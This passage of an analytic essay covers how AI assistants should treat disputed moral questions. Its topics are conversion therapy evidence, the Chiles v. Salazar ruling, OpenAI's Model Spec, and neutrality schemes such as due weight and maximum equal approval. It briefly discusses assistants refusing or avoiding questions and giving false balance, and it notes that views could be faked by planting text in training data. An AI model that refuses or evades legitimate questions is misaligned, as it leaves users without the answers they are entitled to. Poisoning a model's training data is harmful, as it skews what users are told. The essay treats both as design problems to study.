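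The evidence of harm is substantial but mostly correlational. John Blosnich and colleagues (2020) used a national random sample of 1,518 gay, lesbian and bisexual adults, about 7 percent of whom had been through attempts to change their orientation. Those people had nearly twice the odds of having had suicidal thoughts, even after the researchers adjusted for abuse and other adversity in childhood. Paul Sullins, a sociologist and Catholic priest, reanalyzed the same data in *Sexual Orientation Change Efforts Do Not Increase Suicide* (2022). He argued that much of the suicidal behavior came before the therapy, so distress may have led people to seek it. Other researchers have disputed how he determined the order of events.

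The APA task force wrote that it could not say how likely harm was, because nobody had run a rigorous study designed to find out. Jones and Yarhouse found no rise in average distress, though an average can hide serious harm to a few people. The American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry nevertheless stated in 2018 that conversion therapy should have no part in treating children, and the APA strengthened its own opposition in 2021. Neither organization's position depends on knowing the exact risk, because even a modest risk is a good reason for a doctor not to recommend a treatment with no demonstrated benefit.

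An assistant can therefore say firmly that the therapy is very unlikely to change anyone's orientation. It should also report that many people describe serious harm, but it would overstate the evidence by giving a parent a precise risk of suicide.

### The evidence on gender identity

Both organizations also oppose attempts to change a person's gender identity, but the research on this is newer and more limited. The best-known study, by Jack Turban and colleagues (2020), used a survey of 27,715 transgender adults in the United States. Respondents reported whether a professional, such as a psychologist or religious adviser, had ever tried to make them identify only with their sex assigned at birth. Those who reported this pressure had more than twice the odds of having attempted suicide, compared with those who had discussed their gender with a professional without it.

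Roberto D'Angelo and colleagues (2021) replied in *One Size Does Not Fit All* that the survey had recruited only people who identified as transgender at the time. It would have missed anyone who had stopped identifying that way, whether or not counseling was the reason. They also objected that the survey's wording did not distinguish coercion from a therapist's ordinary questions about where the feelings came from.

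Change is also hard to define in children. Devita Singh and colleagues (2021) followed up 139 boys whom a Toronto clinic had seen for gender dysphoria, or distress about one's sex, and found that 88 percent no longer had it by around age 20. Kristina Olson and colleagues (2022) followed 317 children who had already adopted a new name and pronouns, 94 percent of whom still identified as transgender about five years later. The groups were different. More than a third of the Toronto boys had not met the full criteria for a diagnosis, and living as the other gender may have made Olson's children more likely to continue. When a counselor claims credit for a child's change of mind, or for a child's certainty, the same outcome might have happened anyway.

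The alternatives to therapy also differ. A gay teenager who doesn't undergo conversion therapy needs no other treatment for being gay, but a teenager who identifies as transgender may seek puberty blockers or hormones. Experts disagree about how well these treatments work for minors. The Cass Review, which the pediatrician Hilary Cass completed for England's health service in 2024, judged the evidence for them weak. Cass opposed conversion practices, but warned that therapists might avoid these patients if people treated every exploration of a young person's distress as conversion therapy. Many transgender advocates answer that some therapists call their work "exploratory" when their real aim is to prevent transition.

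The dispute over gender identity is partly about the word "conversion" itself, which is mostly not the case for sexual orientation. A parent will learn more by asking a therapist what they would count as success than by asking whether they practice conversion therapy.

### Choosing it for oneself or for a child

Suppose a married man believes that gay sex is wrong and wants to stay with his wife. It isn't irrational for him to want to be rid of his attraction to men. But if a counselor tells him that therapy will probably remove it, his choice rests on a falsehood. The APA task force suggested an alternative for religious clients, in which the counselor helps them work out how to live but doesn't try to change their orientation or decide the outcome in advance. A client can then still choose celibacy or a difficult marriage, without the false hope of becoming straight.

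Progressives often say that such a man's wish comes from having absorbed other people's contempt. Conservatives answer that this dismisses a considered religious conviction. An assistant has little evidence about which is true of a particular user. OpenAI warns, in the passages of its revised Model Spec that Mowshowitz quotes, against a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants. It prefers a model that raises considerations a person may have missed and then leaves the choice to them. An assistant following this approach would tell the man how rarely the therapy works, without telling him that his faith isn't really his own.

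In *Brave New Love*, Brian Earp, Anders Sandberg and Julian Savulescu (2014) considered the possibility that biotechnology could one day alter sexual orientation. If a drug did this safely, nobody could object that it fails or that it injures people. Many progressives would still object, because they think there is nothing to cure and that the drug would increase pressure on gay people to take it. Some conservatives would regard the drug as a legitimate choice. Earp and his colleagues called for safeguards to protect children from such technology.

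Children are a harder case because a fourteen-year-old can't easily refuse. Caitlin Ryan and colleagues (2020) surveyed 245 LGBT young adults in California. Of those who remembered no attempts to change their orientation, 22 percent had attempted suicide, compared with 48 percent of those whose parents had tried to change them at home and 63 percent of those whose parents had also sent them to a therapist or religious leader. The sample was small and not random, and parents who try to change their children may be rejecting them in other ways too, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the therapy.

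Someone who strongly favors parental authority can still accept that parents shouldn't choose a treatment that is unlikely to help a child and carries some risk. A conservative might reply that talking with a counselor who shares the family's faith is more like religious instruction than medicine, and parents may take a child to church. That reply works for a counselor who teaches sexual ethics but not for one who promises a change in attraction, because that promise is a factual claim about what the sessions will do.

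### What the Supreme Court decided

Kaley Chiles is a licensed counselor in Colorado who uses only talk therapy. Some of her young clients are content with their sexual orientation or gender identity, and others want to reduce same-sex attractions or feel more at home in their bodies. Under Colorado's law, she risked fines, probation or the loss of her license if she helped clients make such changes, so she sued. Two lower courts refused to block the law. They reasoned that it regulated professional conduct and affected speech only incidentally, so the state needed only a modest justification.

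On March 31, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for Chiles. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for the majority that Chiles only speaks, and that her speech doesn't become conduct just because the state calls it a treatment. He also pointed out that the law lets a counselor offer a minor acceptance and support in exploring an identity, or assist with a gender transition, but not try to help the same minor change orientation or identity. The Court calls this viewpoint discrimination, which it regards as an especially serious restriction on speech.

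Colorado argued that states have always policed substandard care. Gorsuch answered that no state adopted a licensing bill for counselors until 1976, and that licensing laws have traditionally tested qualifications without dictating a professional's opinions. Patients can sue for malpractice over bad advice, but they have to prove an injury. The law therefore has to pass strict scrutiny, which requires the state to prove that its restriction is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest.

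*Supreme Court sides with therapist in challenge to Colorado's ban* (Howe, 2026) reports that the justices sent the case back to the lower courts to apply the new standard. They did not explicitly strike down the statute, though Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Rules Against LGBTQ 'Conversion Therapy' Ban* reports that the majority made clear the state couldn't legally apply it to Chiles and counselors like her. The ruling doesn't protect physical methods such as electric shocks. Conservative commentators Mauler and Osorio (2026) welcomed the decision in *What SCOTUS Ruled About Conversion Therapy in Chiles v. Salazar* but stressed that it was narrow.

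Two liberal justices, Elena Kagan and Sonia Sotomayor, agreed with the majority, and Kagan explained why in an opinion that Sotomayor joined. She wrote that a law favoring one view over another "skews the marketplace of ideas" (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court, minus Jackson, upholds Constitution in Colorado 'conversion therapy' case*). But a law that regulated the subject without taking a side would raise a "different and more difficult question," as the law firm Dorsey & Whitney (2026) notes. Such a law might, for example, bar counselors from steering minors toward any particular orientation or gender identity.

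Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson was the only dissenter, and she delivered her dissent from the bench. She warned that the ruling "opens a dangerous can of worms" and could weaken states' power to regulate medical care. In her view, talk therapy is health care provided through words, and states may require the therapists they license to meet professional standards. "Like it or not, treatment standards exist in America," she wrote, a line that Ms. Magazine's *14 Powerful Lines From Justice Jackson's Dissent on Conversion Therapy* (2026) used in its headline.

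The majority has a good reply in the history of psychiatry. The American Psychiatric Association classed homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973. If a state had written that consensus into law in 1965, it could have punished counselors for telling gay clients that nothing was wrong with them. Jackson's supporters can answer that today's consensus has better evidence, and that patients can sue for malpractice only after they have been harmed.

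The ruling doesn't imply that conversion therapy works. The First Amendment protects many false and useless statements, and the majority was deciding how strong a justification Colorado needs, not whether Chiles's methods succeed. The title of Alliance for Justice's *Supreme Court Endorses Abusive Anti-LGBTQ+ Treatment for Minors* (2026) blurs this distinction, and so does any supporter who says the ruling vindicates the therapy. Evidence of harm could still matter in the lower courts, where Colorado may try to show that its interest is compelling.

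Critics also compare the case with *United States v. Skrmetti*, the 2025 decision that let Tennessee ban puberty blockers and hormones for minors with gender dysphoria. The Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Chiles v. Salazar* argues that the Court allowed a state to reject medical consensus in *Skrmetti*, then found a similar consensus insufficient to justify Colorado's law. The Court's defenders can reply that a drug isn't speech, so different constitutional rules apply. That explains how both rulings can stand, but it also means a parent can't learn from either one which treatment is safe.

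The First Amendment restrains governments, not private companies, so OpenAI and Anthropic may have their assistants call the therapy ineffective or harmful. The ruling does affect what an assistant should say about the law. It would now be misleading to tell a Colorado parent that no licensed counselor may offer this therapy to a minor.

### OpenAI's example

The October 2025 Model Spec includes an example titled "Condemnation of pseudo-scientific practice." A user wants a paragraph making the case that conversion therapy, whether it targets sexual orientation or gender identity, does harm and belongs to the past. OpenAI approved a reply that cites major medical bodies, mentions links to anxiety, depression and suicidal thoughts, and adds that the criticism is "not a condemnation of any religion or group." OpenAI marked a refusal as a violation.

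OpenAI put the example in its section on hateful content, apparently to make clear that criticizing the practice isn't an attack on religious people. The user had asked for one side's argument, so the example doesn't show how the assistant should answer a neutral question. In a passage closer to that case, OpenAI lets the assistant explain that a practice has no supporting evidence, but tells it not to offer "blanket condemnation" or try to persuade the user. A parent who asks neutrally should therefore get the evidence without being lectured.

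The approved paragraph is fair for sexual orientation, and "linked to" is the right phrase for correlational findings. It is too simple for gender identity, because a reader could take it to condemn every therapist who doesn't immediately affirm a child's stated identity. OpenAI's rule on medical questions could also cause trouble. Under that rule, the assistant should give information and, where appropriate, recommend a licensed professional, but after the Supreme Court's ruling that professional may offer conversion therapy. The assistant would need to tell the parent what to ask before booking.

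OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec in October 2026 and may have removed the example. Mowshowitz complained that many of the examples added then have "overdetermined answers" and so teach a model little about difficult cases. The conversion therapy example has the same weakness because the user wanted criticism and the evidence on orientation supported it, so a worried parent's question would be a better test.

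### Four answers to a worried parent

Suppose a mother writes that her fourteen-year-old son has told her he is gay, and that a friend from church has recommended a counselor who helps boys overcome same-sex attraction. She asks whether to send him. Whichever position its designers hold, an accurate assistant could begin the same way:

> Counseling like this is very unlikely to change whom your son is attracted to. Some people who went through it say it left them depressed or suicidal, though researchers can't say how often that happens. Major medical organizations advise against it.

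A progressive critic of balance would want the answer to continue:

> Please don't send him. Being gay isn't an illness or a moral failing, and he needs to know that you love him as he is. If he seems low, find a therapist who won't try to change him.

A conservative who accepts the evidence might prefer:

> I'd avoid anyone who promises to change his attractions. You can still teach him what your church believes about sex and marriage, and a counselor who shares your faith may be able to help you talk about it without shaming him.

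A defender of the even-handed default would write:

> For those reasons, I'd advise against it. People disagree about whether same-sex relationships are wrong, and I can explain the religious and secular arguments if you'd like. Whatever you believe, you can tell him you love him and ask how he's doing.

The objection that neutrality is a moral stance doesn't dictate any particular advice, but someone persuaded by it would want the assistant to be open about its premises:

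> I'd advise against it. That is partly a moral judgment, because I'm putting your son's well-being ahead of a small chance of changing him. I also won't tell you whether gay relationships are wrong. The company that made me chose that policy, and you may disagree with it.

All four answers advise the mother against the counselor, because the evidence and a widely shared concern for children are enough to settle that question. They differ over what to tell her about homosexuality. A progressive would think the offer to explain both sides suggests that her son's future relationships need defending. A conservative would object that the progressive answer contradicts her church's teaching when she asked only about a counselor. Neither better studies of the therapy nor any of the three tests of openness would resolve this disagreement, because people also disagree about which test to use.

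Now suppose that the child is a fourteen-year-old who was born female and says he is a boy, and that the mother wants a therapist who will explore this before anyone considers medical treatment. The shared opening would be more tentative. Pressuring a child to give up an identity has no demonstrated benefit and may do harm, but talking about the child's feelings with no fixed outcome in mind is a different thing, and researchers can't reliably predict which children will later change their minds. The four positions separate sooner:

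| Position | What it would add |
|---|---|
| Progressive | Use the name and pronouns your child asks for, and choose a therapist who accepts his identity |
| Conservative | Take your time, and choose a therapist who doesn't assume that she should transition |
| Even-handed default | Ask any therapist what outcome they hope for; here are the arguments for and against a change of name and pronouns now |
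| Neutrality as a moral stance | Any choice between "he" and "she" in this answer takes a side, and here is why I chose as I did |

An assistant can avoid choosing a pronoun for a few sentences by writing "your child". In a long conversation the mother will probably notice, and she may take the avoidance as an answer.

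## What follows for writing a specification

A company can't decide in advance how its assistant should answer every user's moral question, so it has to write general rules. Encyclopedia editors and broadcasters have for decades followed rules on treating disputes fairly, and AI researchers have recently proposed some of their own. No rule satisfies all the critics, and the remaining objections differ from rule to rule.

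### Due weight at Wikipedia and the BBC

Wikipedia's "neutral point of view" policy requires articles to cover the significant views that reliable sources have published, in proportion to each view's prominence in those sources, a rule called due weight. The article on the Earth doesn't present the flat-earth theory as a rival account, though the theory has its own article. Editors may not weigh a view by how many editors or members of the public hold it, so a poll showing that millions of people believe something doesn't justify giving it more space.

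In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, the AI researcher Jonathan Stray (2025) highlights a passage of the policy that lets people check whether a text is fair. According to the passage, editors should aim for a text that all the major participants in a dispute would accept as an accurate account of their views, as complete as the context permits, even if they disagree with one another.

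Wikipedia is stricter than the AI companies about moral judgments. Its editors may not write in Wikipedia's own voice that genocide is evil; they have to attribute the judgment to someone. That works because readers don't ask an encyclopedia for its opinion, but people may ask an assistant whether genocide is justified. A reply that only listed who had condemned it would be the false neutrality that OpenAI prohibits.

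The BBC has to show "due impartiality," which means impartiality suited to the subject, the type of program and what the audience expects. It doesn't have to give every view equal time. It also doesn't have to be detached about fundamental democratic principles such as the right to vote and the rule of law, so its guidelines contain a version of the political test of openness. But when the geneticist Steve Jones reviewed its science coverage for its governing body in 2011, he found that it gave too much attention to marginal opinions. In 2018 the BBC told its journalists that they didn't need a denier to balance a debate about climate change.

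The BBC has found it harder to apply impartiality to values than to science. In 2019 President Trump told several congresswomen to go back to the places they came from. The presenter Naga Munchetty said on air that when people had told her to go back to where she came from, it was embedded in racism. The BBC's complaints unit ruled that she had broken the guidelines by also commenting on Trump's motives. The director-general, Tony Hall, overturned the ruling and told staff that the BBC is not impartial about racism. Everyone involved agreed that racism was a settled question, but they still disagreed about what a presenter could say about a particular remark.

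Due weight answers the complaint about Llama 4 and conversion therapy well, since the promoters' claims would get little space next to the clinical evidence. It is a weaker answer to conservatives' complaints, because they dispute which sources are reliable. Wikipedia's editors decided in 2017 to stop using the Daily Mail, a right-leaning British newspaper, as a source in most cases. Larry Sanger, who helped found Wikipedia, has argued since 2020 that it has abandoned neutrality. An assistant that adopted the rule would face the same dispute, and models already rate right-leaning think tanks as less reliable than center-left ones.

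### OpenAI's proportionality clause

In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI told its assistant to present the strongest arguments for each position and to divide its attention according to each position's "level of acceptance and evidential support." The clause may no longer be in force. A comparison of the August and October 2026 versions by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), shows that OpenAI has replaced the heading of the chapter that contained the clause. Anyone who writes a due-weight rule for an assistant will still run into the same two problems.

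Acceptance and evidence can point in opposite directions. In 2024 Gallup found that 37 percent of Americans believed God created humans in their present form within the last 10,000 years. That view would get more than a third of an answer about human origins if the assistant went by acceptance, but almost nothing, say 2 percent, if it went by evidence. If the assistant averaged the two figures, creationism would get about 20 percent of the answer, or 59 words out of 300. If it multiplied them, did the same for the rival view, and divided the answer in proportion to the results (0.37 × 0.02 against 0.63 × 0.98), creationism would get about 1 percent, or 4 words. The clause doesn't tell the assistant how to combine the measures, though OpenAI's separate rule for factual questions favors the evidence.

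The other problem is that nobody has said what evidential support means for a purely moral claim. For example, scientists can tell us how much a pig suffers, but not whether that makes it wrong to kill one for food when you could eat something else. A company could count the judgments of moral experts as evidence, if it could find experts that users would accept. It could also count moral intuitions, as many philosophers do, but then a popular view would be credited twice, once for being accepted and once because many people share the intuition behind it.

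If OpenAI decides that moral claims have no evidential support, the clause would divide space by acceptance alone. One American in twenty is a vegetarian, so the case against eating meat would get 15 words out of 300. That is too few to make the strongest argument for it, which OpenAI also asked for.

I would give views space in proportion to their support on factual questions, but not on moral ones. Once a company has classed a moral question as open, each significant view should get the space its best argument needs, and the assistant can give the polling figures separately. The drawback is that the threshold for a significant view matters more, because a small difference in support can decide whether a view gets a full hearing or none.

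### Separating facts from values

OpenAI's rule classifies whole questions as factual, personal or moral, but a company could apply the distinction to each claim in an answer. Suppose a user asks whether the death penalty should be legal. The assistant would begin with the facts. In 2012 a committee of the National Research Council reviewed the American studies of deterrence and concluded that they don't show whether executions raise homicide rates, lower them or have no effect. American courts have exonerated about 200 people sentenced to death since 1973.

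Next the assistant would set out the moral disagreement over whether a murderer can deserve to die and whether the state may kill a prisoner who is no longer dangerous. It would then explain how the evidence bears on each view. A user who supports executions because they deter murder should know that the research doesn't support that claim. A user who thinks murderers deserve death can ignore the deterrence studies, but the exonerations still matter, because an innocent person doesn't deserve to die.

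This design gives progressive critics factual claims that the assistant hasn't softened to please one side, and it gives conservative critics an assistant that can't present a moral verdict as a research finding. It also takes little work to implement, since it requires no survey or list of approved positions.

But the assistant still has to choose which facts to include. Stray points out that a writer can mislead readers with only true statements, by leaving out key facts, picking convenient examples or questioning only one side's sources. An answer that described three exonerated men and no murder victims would be accurate but slanted. Some words also describe and judge at the same time. The US Constitution bans cruel and unusual punishments, which requires courts to ask whether lethal injection is "cruel." That question is about both pain and what the state may inflict, so the word doesn't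 fit under either heading.

Separation is least useful where people hardly dispute the facts. After reporting all the research on same-sex marriage, an assistant still has to decide whether to present the moral case against it.

### Publishing the settled questions

OpenAI has promised users of its own products, such as ChatGPT, "transparency into the important rules and reasons" behind its models' behavior. 日本時事新聞 reports that the promise remains in the October 2026 version of its specification, the eighth since May 2024, and that OpenAI keeps a public log of changes. Outsiders can see when a rule changes, but they can't easily tell which moral questions OpenAI considers settled, because it has given only a handful of examples. Someone who wants to know how ChatGPT treats polygamy or paid surrogacy has to ask it, and the answer may vary.

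A company could publish a list with its reasons. Here are four entries that a company might write, with the objections it should expect:

| Question | Treatment | Published reason | Who would object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should slavery be legal? | Settled: no | Slavery violates a basic right | Hardly anyone |
| Can therapy change sexual orientation? | Settled: very unlikely | Clinical research | Some religious counselors |
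| Should same-sex couples be allowed to marry? | Settled: yes | Citizens have equal rights | Many religious conservatives |
| Is abortion wrong? | Open | Informed people disagree about the status of a fetus | People on both sides who think a basic right is at stake |

The reasons matter more than the verdicts, because readers can check the reasons for consistency. Informed people also disagree about same-sex marriage, so a conservative could ask why disagreement justifies treating abortion as an open question but not marriage. The company would have to argue that equal citizenship settles the marriage question but not the abortion question, or change an entry.

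A list like this is the most direct response to people who say that neutrality is itself a moral stance, because their main objection is to a company hiding the moral view it acts on. It would also let conservatives count how many verdicts go against them. But it wouldn't make any of the verdicts correct, and if it listed same-sex marriage as an open question, it would put an insult to married gay users in writing.

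OpenAI would have to change one of its rules to fit. Under its 2025 text, when a user presses the assistant to pick a side, the assistant should remind the user that its response doesn't necessarily reflect OpenAI's point of view. In OpenAI's example, a user claims that he will be punished unless the assistant takes a side in a debate, and the assistant flips an imaginary coin. The reminder is accurate there, but it would be misleading if the assistant added it to an answer that slavery was wrong, because OpenAI chose that answer and trained the assistant to give it.

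Lists also have practical limits. Stray expects an assistant with many users to face thousands or millions of controversial questions that nobody foresaw, so the company's reasons would need to cover cases the list omits. Campaign groups and officials can also target published entries. Most users will never read the list, so the assistant would have to tell them in a sentence when an answer rests on one of the company's moral judgments.

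### Eight approximations to neutrality

Fisher and colleagues argue that an assistant can't be fully neutral but can come closer to it in eight ways. They sort these by whether they apply to a single answer, to one system's behavior across many answers, or to the whole range of systems people can choose from:

| Level | Approximation | What it involves | Main costs they list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Refusal | Declining to respond | Frustrates users and can keep people from learning their rights |
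| Answer | Avoidance | Giving related information without answering | Confuses users, and a bare fact can look like an endorsement |
| Answer | Reasonable pluralism | Presenting every reasonable view | Someone has to define "reasonable"; answers get long; weak views can look credible |
| Answer | Output transparency | Labeling a slanted answer as slanted | The slanted content can still do harm |
| System | Uniform neutrality | Treating different users and matching topics alike | Answers are generic |
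| System | Reflective neutrality | Mirroring each user's own slant | Reinforces what users already believe |
| System | System transparency | Documenting the system's slant and its sources | Users who know about a slant can still be swayed by it |
| Range of systems | Neutrality through diversity | Offering many systems with different slants | Contradictory answers, information overload and some unsafe systems |

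They also rated each approximation on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and how much control it leaves the user. None did well on both safety and user control. Uniform neutrality came closest to doing well on all five, falling short only on user control. These ratings are the researchers' judgments, not measurements, but the conflict between safety and control matches the main disagreement among the critics. GLAAD wants more protection for a teenager who asks about conversion therapy, while conservatives suspect that such protection is how a company's moral views get into the assistant's answers.

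A way of approximating neutrality can work for a single answer but fail for the system as a whole. If an assistant refuses to joke about either party, its refusals are neutral both individually and as a pattern. If it refuses only jokes about Democrats, each refusal still looks neutral by itself, and a user would have to ask for jokes about both parties to find the slant. Anthropic uses paired prompts to look for this kind of slant.

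Uniform neutrality also applies across languages and countries. Fisher and colleagues require a model to respond to a question in about the same way whatever background information it has about the user. Stray cites research by Emillie de Keulenaar in which language models gave different answers about which country Nagorno-Karabakh belongs to, depending on whether she asked in Armenian or Azerbaijani. OpenAI's 2025 text rules out similar inconsistency on moral questions by barring local versions of ChatGPT from overriding defaults such as objectivity, except where the law requires it. ChatGPT should therefore treat same-sex marriage the same way for a gay user in Lagos as for one in Amsterdam. Mowshowitz found this part of the document unchanged in 2026.

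Under reflective neutrality, a progressive and a conservative would each hear their own view, which would prevent many complaints. But neither would learn why others disagree, and OpenAI's revised Model Spec rules out guessing which view a user wants.

Neutrality through diversity relies on the market to supply assistants with different views. xAI already sells Grok on its politics, and Microsoft published its own AI rulebook in September 2026, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026). Fisher and colleagues thought in 2025 that the market wasn't diverse enough, because most models leaned liberal. In any case, Stray doubts that diversity would be enough, because it would steer people into bubbles that match their views. No designer can work out the right moral stance on every issue in every country either, so even a partisan assistant needs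 a default.

Fisher and colleagues suggest a "Political Nutrition Label" to help people choose among systems. It would break a model's slant into parts, such as its lean on economic and on social issues, and list likely sources of that slant, including the training data and the makeup of the teams that built and tested the model. They want separate labels for different countries and languages, which is sensible because OpenAI's models look left-leaning in the United States and centrist in Sweden. But someone would have to work out where the center is in each country. They leave open whether companies, governments or users should design the label.

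They also tested which answer-level approximations four models used: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek's R1 and Meta's Llama 3.3. On 150 political topics, each phrased in 20 ways, GPT-4o set out several views 99.3 percent of the time. R1 took a side without saying so in about 21 percent of its answers, and Llama 3.3 did so in 8 percent. The researchers then turned the articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into 48 questions, which they thought deserved direct answers. GPT-4o answered 64.6 percent of them directly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet set out several views on 68.8 percent and avoided another 16.7 percent.

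Claude appeared to show false balance on most questions about human rights, but some of that balance may have been justified. The declaration covers paid holidays as well as slavery, and reasonable people disagree about whether paid holidays are a human right. GPT-4o classified all the answers, including its own, and two people who checked a small sample agreed only 75 percent of the time. The companies have since replaced all four models, so the test is more useful as a method than as a description of current assistants.

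### Maximum equal approval

Stray rejects neutrality of effect, because an assistant trained to leave people's votes unchanged would have to hide good reasons for changing them. He instead proposes a numerical version of Wikipedia's test. Researchers would show a possible answer to people on each side of a dispute and ask whether it fairly represents their view, among others. The share who say yes is that side's approval. By default, the assistant would give the answer with "maximum equal approval," which is the one that gets the highest approval from whichever side approves of it least.

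Suppose researchers test two answers about abortion:

| Answer | Approval on side 1 | Approval on side 2 | Approval both sides reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 40% | 40% |
| B | 65% | 60% | 60% |

The rule picks B. Stray also describes the goal as getting the same percentage of each side to approve. Read strictly, that would favor an answer with 30 percent approval on each side over B, which nobody would want. Choosing the answer with the highest shared approval avoids this problem.

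The result of Stray's rule doesn't depend on the size of each side. If side 1 makes up four-fifths of the public, 72 percent of the public approves of A and 64 percent approves of B, so a simple vote would choose A. Stray's rule still chooses B. The rule protects small groups from the dominant view, as progressives want, and keeps San Francisco policy staff from deciding how answers are worded, as conservatives want.

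The result depends heavily on who counts as a side. Suppose side 2 consists of equal numbers of moderates and hard-liners, and the researchers decide to treat them as separate groups:

| Group | Approves of A | Approves of B |
|---|---|---|
| Side 1 | 80% | 65% |
| Side 2, moderates | 45% | 90% |
| Side 2, hard-liners | 35% | 30% |

Side 2's overall approval is the same as before, 40 percent for A and 60 percent for B. But the lowest figure is now 35 percent for A and 30 percent for B, so the rule picks A. Nobody has changed their mind, but because the hard-liners slightly preferred A, the moderates have lost B, which nearly all of them liked.

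Stray calls the choice of groups perhaps the most challenging part of his proposal. He would include positions that many people hold or that have serious consequences for many people. He thinks researchers can handle only three to five groups at a time. He also warns that someone could make a position look significant by faking support for it, for example by planting text in a model's training data.

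A simpler trick, which his essay doesn't discuss, is for a side to withhold approval it honestly feels. Suppose there is also an answer C that leans toward side 2, with 45 percent approval on side 1 and 75 percent on side 2. If everyone is honest, B still wins with 60 percent. But if a third of the people on side 2 who approve of B say that they don't, B's approval on that side falls to 40 percent, and C, which side 2 prefers, wins with 45.

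Side 1 can do the same to B and C until A wins. If both sides try it, the ratings mostly measure how well each side organizes. Researchers could make this harder by choosing raters at random and asking anyone who rejects an answer to point to the sentence that misrepresents their view. People in a paid survey have little reason to bluff, but activists would once they knew the ratings determined ChatGPT's answers to everyone.

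In a 2026 experiment, the closest thing to a test of this rule, Stray and his coauthors had Americans rate balanced and one-sided answers. Both sides approved of the balanced answers about equally, and much more than of answers that argued against their own side, so the balanced answers do much better under the rule. But the experiment compared a few prepared answers rather than searching for the best possible one, and participants had nothing to gain by bluffing. Approval could also be far lower on the most bitter disputes. Stray guesses that the best answer on whether the war in Gaza is a genocide might get only 20 percent approval on each side.

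High approval doesn't make an answer accurate. Stray expects people who care about accuracy to reject an answer that leaves out important evidence, which seems right when both sides care about it. But promoters of conversion therapy might reject any answer in which the assistant says it rarely works. If they count as a side, the rule will favor vaguer answers, and progressives will have the same complaint they had about Llama 4. Stray is more willing than OpenAI to give fringe views a hearing. He thinks an assistant talking to a flat-earther should include the best arguments for a flat Earth, and he hopes the arguments for a round one will be more convincing.

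He defends equal treatment on the grounds that people who hold opposing views have equal dignity, whatever the quality of their views. That is a moral premise, and he readily accepts that AI systems can't be value-free.

### Choices that no design removes

Researchers can survey only those who are able to answer, so they can't ask pigs whether eating meat is wrong or a fetus whether abortion is. An 1858 survey of American voters about slavery would have left out nearly everyone who was enslaved. Stray's suggestion to include positions with serious consequences for many people could have brought in enslaved people's views, but only if the researchers had already recognized them as people with a claim to be heard. Due weight would also have mostly left out their views, because few publishers in 1858 would have printed them.

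A company also needs a baseline. Someone has to decide which requests match before an assistant can treat matching requests alike. Someone also has to decide whether a nutrition label measures slant from the midpoint between the parties or from public opinion. Maximum equal approval requires a population to survey, though not a political center. Americans and Swedes would probably approve of different answers about gun control, so a company that wants one answer for both has to decide how much weight to give each country.

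Finally, someone has to decide which questions are closed. Stray's rule applies only to controversial questions, and he assumes that questions without real debate have a reasonable consensus answer. That amounts to the social test, which would have treated the imprisonment of Japanese Americans as a closed question in 1942. Fisher and colleagues decided that questions about universal rights needed direct answers, and they acknowledged that their choices were subjective. A company that separates facts from values still has to decide when to give a verdict on the values.

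OpenAI has asked the public to help with such choices. For *Collective alignment* (2025), it surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world about how its models should behave. It found that respondents largely agreed with the Model Spec, and adopted changes where they didn't. According to Constantin, OpenAI has also asked the public where they disagree with the balance in the 2026 Model Spec.

Broad agreement can hide the objections that matter most here. If 85 percent of people accept a rule and nearly all the rest are religious conservatives, the rule has the problem that conservative critics describe. A thousand people spread over twenty countries would also be only fifty per country, too few to tell what any minority thinks. OpenAI could report agreement separately for each group, though it would still be choosing the groups, and it could publish the objections it rejected along with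 its reasons.
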